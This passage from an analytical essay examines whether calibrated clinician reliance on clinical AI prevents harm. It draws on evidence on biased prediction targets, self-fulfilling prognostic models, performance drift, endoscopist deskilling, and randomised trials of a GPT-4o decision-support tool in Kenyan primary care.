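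If the clinician could judge every piece of advice correctly, the group difference alone would not lead to wrong decisions. But the clinician and the software may find the same patients difficult, for instance because both learned from records in which such patients were rare. Suppose the clinician is also 95% accurate for the 900 and 45% accurate for the 100, and that errors are independent within each group. Even with perfect reliance, both would be wrong about roughly two of the 900 patients and 30 of the 100, so the smaller group would have more than 90% of the remaining errors.

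A hospital can detect such a group only if it looks for it. If the hospital tested the software on 200 patients, about 20 would belong to the group, which is enough to detect a difference this large. If the group made up only 1% of patients, the test would include about two of them, and the hospital could learn almost nothing from their results.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Software can also mislead clinicians when it predicts its target well for every group but the target is not what patients need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents this problem in software that a large American hospital used to select patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. Patients with the highest risk scores qualified automatically, and the software prompted primary-care doctors to consider enrolling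 those with somewhat lower scores.

The software predicted the cost of patients' care about equally well for Black and white patients, but the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients. Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting patients by illness rather than cost would have raised the share of Black patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

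A doctor who checked the software against the costs it was trained to predict would have found little wrong, because patients with low scores usually did have low costs. If a doctor enrolled a very ill patient with a low score and the patient's costs stayed low, her decision would look like a mistake when judged by costs, even though the patient's illness justified it. Doctors who knew their patients could correct some of the scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this made up for only a small part of the bias. Training the software to predict health instead would have reduced the bias more.

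### Would a fuller kind of calibration solve this?

A defender of calibrated reliance could reply that these examples define calibration too narrowly, and that clinicians should match their reliance to how good the advice is for this patient, in this group, given the harm each mistake would do. This reply is reasonable, and it answers some of the objections better than others.

| Source of harm | What fuller calibration could add | What it would miss |
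|---|---|---|
| Averages over groups | The accuracy for each group | Groups that are unknown or too small to measure |
| Severity | A threshold that reflects the harms | Who decides how much each harm counts |
| Shared errors | How often agreed answers are wrong | Which agreed answers are wrong |
| Omissions | How often silence is wrong | Actions that nobody considered |
| A wrong target | Nothing, if the target stays the same | The patient's actual need |

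Differences between patient groups and in the severity of errors are the easiest problems to address. If the software showed that it was right for only 45% of patients like this one, the clinician would have good reason to discount its advice. If it showed a 3% risk of a clot next to a 2% threshold for scanning, the clinician would know to order the scan. The hospital would still need enough data, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, but the hospital can work on these problems.

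When the clinician and the model make the same error, fuller calibration helps only by showing when to look for more evidence. In Amoei and colleagues' invented audit, the clinicians and the model agreed in 860 cases and were both wrong in 15, or 1.7%. Suppose every agreed answer was "no clot". If the threshold for scanning were a 2% risk of a clot, the hospital should not scan these patients, because the scans would do more harm than the missed clots. All the decisions would be justified, but 15 people would still go home with a clot. If the threshold were 1%, the hospital should scan all 860, but the protection would then come from the scans, since the clinicians and the model had no disagreement to resolve.

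The same is true when software gives no alert on a question it was designed to answer. A hospital can measure how many unflagged patients have sepsis and decide whether to check them another way, but it cannot calculate a miss rate for a test or diagnosis that nobody thought to include in the software.

Calibration cannot correct a wrong target, because it only compares predictions with that target. A model that predicts patients' costs could be perfectly calibrated for every group of patients and still send help to the wrong people. Someone has to measure patients' needs separately to find the problem, and the obvious next step is to change what the model predicts. Even a model with the right target is calibrated only on past patients, and that calibration may no longer hold once using the model changes what happens to later patients.

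Some harm also comes after a correct decision. A patient with a real clot may bleed on the right drug, or wait too long for it. If a defender widened the definition of calibrated reliance again to cover the choice of drug, the speed of treatment and the patient's response, the term would mean little more than "whatever makes care safe", and the third premise would be true only by definition.

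## How use changes patients, clinicians and the model

The fourth premise is that what a hospital learned about its software and clinicians before adoption stays true in daily use. Adoption can undermine this. The software's advice changes which patients get treatment, which changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to judge that advice. Clinicians may lose skills or habits they had when researchers tested them. Patients, scanners and the software also change for reasons unrelated to adoption.

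### A prediction that makes itself come true

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would have benefited and giving it to those who gain nothing.

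The figures below are invented. Before the hospital had the model, it treated all 200 patients.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survived when all were treated | Survived when only slow-growing tumours were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model now looks better at distinguishing survivors from patients who die. Because the model gives only two predictions, its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure of discrimination used earlier, is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before the change, both shares were 60 of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, they are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, so the AUC is 0.71.

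A physician who followed the model would probably come to trust it more. Four in five of the patients she left untreated would die within six months, which would seem to confirm that radiotherapy would have been futile. Only the outcomes of treated patients with fast-growing tumours could show otherwise, and she no longer treats those patients. The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

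A mathematical proof shows that when a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good predicted outlook, and the treatment does not worsen the outcome being predicted in any group, the model's AUC never falls after deployment. If the hospital previously treated everyone, the new policy harms any group that benefited from the treatment and no longer receives it. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so good validation results do not rule out this harm. In simulations, such harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

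The reverse can happen too. Suppose another model classifies 100 patients as at high risk of death, of whom 40 would die, and 100 as at low risk, of whom 10 would die. The hospital gives the high-risk group a new drug that halves their deaths.

| Use of the prediction | AUC before | AUC after | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor outlook | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more |
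| Give a new drug to patients at high risk | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer |

A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the one that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results after deployment, such as those of the sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals ran, could partly reflect the model helping patients. That explanation would apply to a sepsis model only if early treatment prevented sepsis altogether, because treating existing sepsis sooner could save lives without making a correct alert look false.

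### Why lasting calibration can be a bad sign

Checking calibration would have exposed the change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues' second result is that a model that stays calibrated after deployment has not changed the outcomes it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. For each group of patients:

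change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival

For the fast-growing tumours this is −100% × 20 percentage points, or −20 points. The original 40% could have stayed correct only if one of the two factors had been zero, because the hospital treated these patients as before or because radiotherapy made no difference to their survival. If a hospital's model stays perfectly calibrated year after year, it may be because nobody acts on its predictions.

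"Useless" is slightly too strong, because the result concerns only the outcome the model predicts. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%. The model would have remained calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

Updating the model with recent data is the usual remedy for lost calibration, but it can make the radiotherapy problem harder to find. If the hospital updates its model with the new patients, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%. The model is calibrated again and its AUC is still 0.71, but the case for withholding treatment looks stronger.

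Both results assume that patients differ in only one yes-or-no feature, that treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They also assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and now follows a strict threshold. Real physicians make exceptions, which preserve some evidence about what treatment would have done. Real models also use many features, so patients who gain and patients who lose can receive the same prediction, and their changes can cancel out. The model could then stay calibrated even though its use changed individual patients' outcomes. The exact theorems may not carry over to real hospitals, but the underlying problem requires only that treatment affect the predicted outcome.

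Better reliance on the survival prediction would not have helped, because the physician needed to know how long a patient would live with radiotherapy and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models built to estimate that difference. This model, too, predicted the wrong target, and the added danger here is that the hospital's later results make it seem right.

### When the patients, equipment or software change

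Performance drift is a change over time in how well software works. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, distinguishes drift caused by a changing mix of patients, drift caused by changes in workflow or record-keeping, and drift that neither explains.

A change in record-keeping can weaken a model. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its most informative input was the recorded reason for the scan. That entry was "None Given" for about 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for 5% to 6% by the time the hospital acted on the predictions. The model's AUC had already fallen from 0.65 to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test, when it ran without affecting care. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that developers also update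 mammography software regularly, so a radiologist's experience may be with a version the hospital has replaced.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to estimate the chance that a veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The score covers more than five million people. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to the veterans whose scores were in the top tenth.

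| Year of score | Died or entered hospital, all veterans | Died or entered hospital, top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

High scores were right about 18% of the time in 2016 and about 14% by 2020. The higher false positive rate meant that about 18,000 more veterans were wrongly marked as high-risk. The score was still nearly as good at finding the right people, since the top tenth contained about 48% of those who died or entered hospital in each year. Almost all of the decline in how often high scores were right came from the outcome becoming rarer, during years that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A nurse who had learned what a high score meant in 2016 would have been overconfident in it by 2020, even though the formula had not changed.

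The administration began using the score in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues started their analysis in January 2023, about two years after the last of these outcomes.

A British team noticed drift much sooner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Google's mammography software silently at two London screening services. The software had recommended recalling 6.5% of women for further tests in older data from five services, but it recommended recalling 11.3% at one London service and 12.3% at the other. The team noticed the increase at a review after about two weeks and changed the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

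The software ranked mammograms about as well in the new data as in the old, with an AUC of 0.98 in both. But the team deployed it in 2023 with a threshold derived from 2016 images. Equipment may have contributed, because even in the older data the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model.

The London services found about eight cancers per 1,000 women. If the software flagged all eight, about one flag in eight would be right at a recall rate of 6.5%, but only one in 15 at 12%. A radiologist who had learned how much to trust flags at the lower rate would trust them too much at the higher one.

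Models do not always drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021 and found that their AUCs stayed stable. But AUC does not depend on how common a condition is, and at one hospital the share of patients with kidney injury rose from 14.6% to 17.6%. A stable AUC therefore does not show that an alert still indicated the same risk.

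### Whether clinicians lose skill

Clinicians may also become less able to find disease without the software. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

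| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can become cancer, so finding fewer of them matters to patients. The six-point fall in the detection rate in examinations without AI had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, senior researcher Yuichi Mori suggested that earlier trials may also have exaggerated AI's benefit. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at finding adenomas without it, those trials may have compared AI with weakened unaided performance.

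The study was observational, so other things may have changed along with the software. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI. The share of men rose after the centres introduced AI, but men have more adenomas, so that change should have raised detection. A better reason for doubt is that detection with the software was three points lower than before the centres had it, although randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection. The gap could be due to chance, or the later patients could have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal from a single study with a limited design.

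Later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
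|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would do little to help a hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, since its confidence interval for experienced endoscopists is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

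A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions because its centre kept AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. But endoscopists might have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a loss from using AI.

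A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that endoscopists in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. However, the patients were matched but not randomised, and a cancer is usually easier to see than a small polyp, so more patients with serious disease may have gone to the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, endoscopists can keep their unaided skill but become less attentive when they use AI, and a test of unaided skill would miss the problem.

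Loss of skill could also make patients less safe without affecting the usual measures of reliance. The invented radiologist described earlier was right in 100 of the 150 cases that the AI got wrong, and she kept her answer in 60 of those 100, an RSR of 60%. Suppose the number she got right fell by a fifth, to 80, about the same as the relative fall in adenoma detection in Poland. If she kept her answer in 48 of those 80, her RSR would still be 60%. But she and the AI would now both be wrong in 70 cases instead of 50, so even with perfect reliance her accuracy would be 93%, down from 95%.

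### Reliance at the end of a shift

Most measurements of reliance come from short experiments, in which clinicians have time set aside for the cases. An emergency physician has other patients waiting and must decide whether to consult the software at all.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within a shift, the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour (95% interval 17% to 38%).

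At the same hourly rate of decline, a physician who opened the system for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use during shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but later hours may also be busier, or physicians may have already made up their minds about the patients they see then. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the decline from week to week, since physicians rest between shifts. They may have lost interest in a new tool or learned when it was worth the time. The odds that they used it were still about three times as high for radiology consultations, so at least some of the decline could reflect sensible choices.

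RAIR and RSR would not reflect a drop in use, whatever its cause, because they count only advice that a clinician has seen. Suppose that when physicians open the system, they adopt 80% of the correct advice they need. If they open it for a random 68% of patients, they benefit from 54% of such advice across all patients. If they open it for a random 30%, the share falls to 24%, although their measured RAIR is still 80%.

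Tiredness may have a different effect when advice appears unrequested. A tired physician who has to open a program may skip it, but a tired radiologist cannot avoid seeing a mark on the image and may accept it without checking. That would fit the earlier reports that people catch fewer of a system's errors near the end of a shift. A rested volunteer's RSR could then overstate how well patients are protected from wrong advice at night, just as a rested volunteer's RAIR could overstate how much patients benefit from good advice. The SHAKED trial is evidence only that tired physicians skip advice they have to open. To measure whether tiredness also makes clinicians accept wrong advice, researchers would have to compare how the same clinicians handle it early and late in real shifts.

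### What monitoring can detect

Continuous monitoring works best for changes that show up before anyone knows how patients fared. The London team caught its problem in two weeks because it could measure the recall rate without waiting for diagnoses. A hospital can likewise track missing data, the share of patients flagged, and how often clinicians open or override the advice.

| What the hospital tracks | When it knows | What it can miss |
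|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | Days | Wrong flags that leave the total unchanged |
| Advice opened or overridden | Days | Whether the clinicians were right |
| Diagnoses of flagged and unflagged patients | Weeks to years | Disease that treatment prevented or nobody looked for |
| Deaths and complications before and after adoption | Months to years | Other changes during the same period |

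Accuracy takes longer to check, particularly when disease is rare. Kelly and colleagues found that results varied greatly from week to week. The two services in their study together screened about 1,400 women a week, of whom about 11 had a cancer found by screening. If the software's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss roughly one more each week. The services would need about 85 cancers, or almost two months of screening, to detect that change reliably. Cancers that appear between screening rounds can take up to three years to be found.

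A hospital can also miss a model's deterioration if it looks only at the average AUC over several years. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits through a model that predicted which patients would need admission. Its AUC was 0.860 in the original data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, which looks like a slight improvement, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Plots of the AUC and the bed error over time showed that performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022.

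More data cannot show whether a patient stayed well because of treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate overnight, the physician gives fluids and antibiotics, and the patient is well in the morning. The prediction may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked, and the hospital's record is the same in both cases. If the hospital counts successful treatments as false alarms when it updates the model, the new version may give lower scores to patients like those whom treatment saved.

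A silent run avoids this, because advice that nobody sees cannot change treatment. It can show how accurate the software is on a hospital's current patients, but it cannot show how clinicians rely on the advice, and it ends when the hospital starts to use that advice. After that, the hospital can compare outcomes in important groups of patients before and after adoption. Van Amsterdam and colleagues support monitoring outcomes and treatment decisions in this way, but warn that other policies and general trends can distort the comparison. They consider the best test to be a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the software and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians lack it. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial could detect the 20 additional deaths that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the rising AUC.

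## What trials with patients show about harm

Most of the evidence so far is about decisions, and a better decision does not always help the patient. Enrico Coiera, an Australian health informatics researcher, describes an information value chain in which software gives a clinician information, the information changes a decision, the decision changes the patient's care, and the care changes the patient's outcome. Some of the value can be lost at each link. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* points out that detecting more disease may not help patients if staffing and access to treatment stay the same.

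Suppose a language model has a useful suggestion for 200 of 1,000 patients, and the clinician acts on it for 100 of them. Sixty of these patients get the new test or drug, and the rest cannot afford it or do not come back. Most of the 60 have infections that would have cleared up anyway, so the change makes a difference to three. With perfect reliance, the clinician would have acted on all 200 useful suggestions. If the same proportions of patients had then received the test or drug and benefited, the software would have made a difference to only six of the 1,000.

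Harm passes along the same chain. A clinician may accept a wrong suggestion, but the patient may recover despite it.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to see whether AI advice changed their outcomes. Penda Health, a private company, runs the clinics, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes independently. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool called AI Consult, while another 51 used the same record system without it. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

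The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, excluding anyone who needed emergency care on arrival. Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which patients had been in the AI group.

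| Outcome within 14 days | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the AI and found no other sign that it was dangerous. According to the paper's abstract, the assistance "was safe". But according to its discussion, the lack of a difference should not be taken as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe. The data support this more cautious reading, because the interval for death or admission ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds with the AI to almost a doubling.

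### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the raw figures, slightly more patients had treatment failures with the AI than without it, but in the adjusted analysis, the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with the AI. Public accounts of the trial differ in which result they report. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both correctly add that the difference was not significant.

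The likely cause is that the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. The researchers randomised officers, not clinics or patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the AI and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a raw comparison mixes the difference between clinics with the effect of the AI.

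Invented figures for two clinics show how this can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The failure rate is a fifth lower with the AI at each clinic, but higher with the AI overall, because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common.

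The trial's statistical model adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. Without the adjustment for officers, a few officers with many failures could raise the rate in one group whatever the AI did. The adjusted result was the main analysis and is a better guide than the raw one. It showed about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Still, the adjustment moved the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77 in a trial with only 196 failures, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Failure counts for each clinic and officer would make the adjustment easier to check.

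### Better notes, similar care

The clearest benefit was in the written record. The expert panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. According to the University of Birmingham, the reviewers did not know which officers had used the AI.

A better plan in the record may not mean the officer decided differently. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been rating the AI's own text. The trial also measured some of the care patients received, and Agweyu and colleagues report these counts.

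| Care received | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, among patients with a high fever | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Treatment started, among those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Diabetes test, among those identified as at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5%) | 92 of 1,578 (6%) |
| Referral to a nutritionist, among eligible children | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |

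None of these differences was significant, and most of the groups are too small to reveal a modest effect. The diabetes figures show that follow-up can fail even after a clinician has recognised a problem. Officers in both groups judged about half of the patients they assessed to be at risk, but only about one in 18 of those at-risk patients had a test. A more accurate warning about diabetes would help few people if so few were tested afterwards.

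Care may also have improved without changing many outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary-care patients have conditions that get better on their own, so even meaningful improvements in reasoning may have only small effects that are hard to measure.

Researchers can avoid relying on notes by having a second clinician see the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed such a study at two clinics in Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians who treated the same patients then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided another check. This design can show whether a plan suits the patient, not just the notes, but it doesn't measure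 what happens to patients afterwards.

### What officers did with red alerts

A red alert meant that the software had found a critical problem in the officer's notes. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. Whether officers relied on the AI as badly as these results suggest depends on what "unjustified" means.

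The article describes it only as the panel's view of whether the officer was clinically justified in following or not following the advice. The counts in the article's flow diagram show which responses the panel meant.

| Panel's view of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 |
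| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 |

More than two-thirds of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed part of the advice, and only 15 from officers who had followed all of it. The 71.6% therefore mostly reflects incomplete use of good advice and provides little information about over-reliance.

The panel also seems to have judged responses mainly by the quality of the advice. It accepted 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, and 180 of those 195 alerts were safe. It rejected 214 of the 232 decisions not to follow an alert, and 215 of those 232 alerts were safe or neutral. This is close to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, so Guo and colleagues' objection applies to it. An officer might have ignored a sensible suggestion because the patient had refused the test or the pharmacy had run out of the drug,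 and the panel could not have known this unless the officer wrote it down.

The table also offers rare evidence of how well clinicians tell good advice from bad in ordinary care. Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts outright, compared with 22% of the safe ones, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. But they fully followed about a fifth of the alerts in each group.

The conclusion depends on whether following part of the advice counts as following it. If it does, officers followed 78% of safe alerts and resisted 40% of unsafe ones. These rates, which are roughly equivalent to RAIR and RSR, add up to 118%, where 100% would mean that officers did not distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice. If only following all of the advice counts, the rates are 20% and 79%, which add up to just under 100%. Sivaraman and colleagues' objection to reliance measures applies here. The resistance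 rates are also imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe alerts.

Even so, the counts suggest that most of the unused benefit was in good alerts that officers ignored. Per 1,000 red alerts, officers ignored 206 good ones and followed 25 unsafe ones at least in part. The counts don't measure how serious each case was, so they can't establish whether following the 25 did more harm than following the 206 could have prevented.

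### Earlier studies at the same clinics

Penda Health had already tested an almost identical version of AI Consult between January and April 2025. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 in total. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

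Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. However, two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their agreement was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

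The groups differed much less in what patients reported. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 61% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

The two Kenyan studies are compatible. By the physicians' standards, about half of all visits contained a treatment error, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors therefore did not lead to a failure that the trial could detect. A tool can prevent many such errors but still change the outcome for very few patients.

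The 2025 study also offers some evidence that clinicians' reliance can be changed. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left the final alert red in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

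This is consistent with better reliance leading to fewer errors, but it does not prove it. The software and the coaching changed together, and the two estimates of the reduction are imprecise enough to overlap. The target also rewarded compliance with the software, so a clinician who followed every alert, even the wrong ones, would probably have scored very well. Since most red alerts seem to have been sound, encouraging clinicians to follow more of them may well have helped. With a worse system, the same ranking could have encouraged automation bias.

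Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the last response about treatment was green, and diagnostic errors in 21% of those where the last response about diagnosis was green. The rates after a final red response were higher, at 68% and 46%, so the colours were informative. But in the physicians' judgement, at least, a clinician who took green to mean that the plan was sound would often have been wrong.

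Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice actively caused harm. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study and that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. About half of the clinicians could not see the alerts, so the deaths do not necessarily mean that anyone ignored one.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported more worrying results for an older version. It covered 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, and the officers' final notes at least partly reflected 67 of these (58%). By the researchers' count, officers acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

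On these figures, officers were more likely to accept harmful advice than helpful advice. But a later audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer who changed nothing would seem to have accepted harmful advice, although the officer and the AI had never disagreed. At least some of the 67 cases were therefore shared errors, which better reliance could not have prevented. Follow-up found no harm to patients from the AI's bad advice, but 67 cases are too few to rule out harm in one case in 25.

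### What a trial of this size can miss

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few changes to ordinary care have such a large effect, and an AI tool could harm many people without coming close to doubling the failure rate. If a tool raised failures from 2.0% to 2.4%, there would be about 1,600 more failures across Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

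The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 0.020 and 0.024, this gives 7.84 × 0.0430 / 0.000016, or about 21,000 patients per group. That would be enough only if patients' results were independent, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. Doing the same here gives about 32,000 per group, almost seven times as many as the trial had. A trial with 4,700 patients per group would miss the increase about four times out of five.

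The adjusted result is more informative than this calculation suggests. The upper limit of its interval is an odds ratio of 1.08, and a rise from 2.0% to 2.4% would be an odds ratio of about 1.2, so the trial provides evidence against an increase of that size. This is partly because the estimate happened to favour the AI. If the estimate had been exactly 1, an interval of the same width would have run from about 0.71 to 1.40 and allowed for a failure rate of 2.8%. The evidence also depends on the adjustment for clinics and officers, because the raw comparison doesn't rule out a rise to 2.4%.

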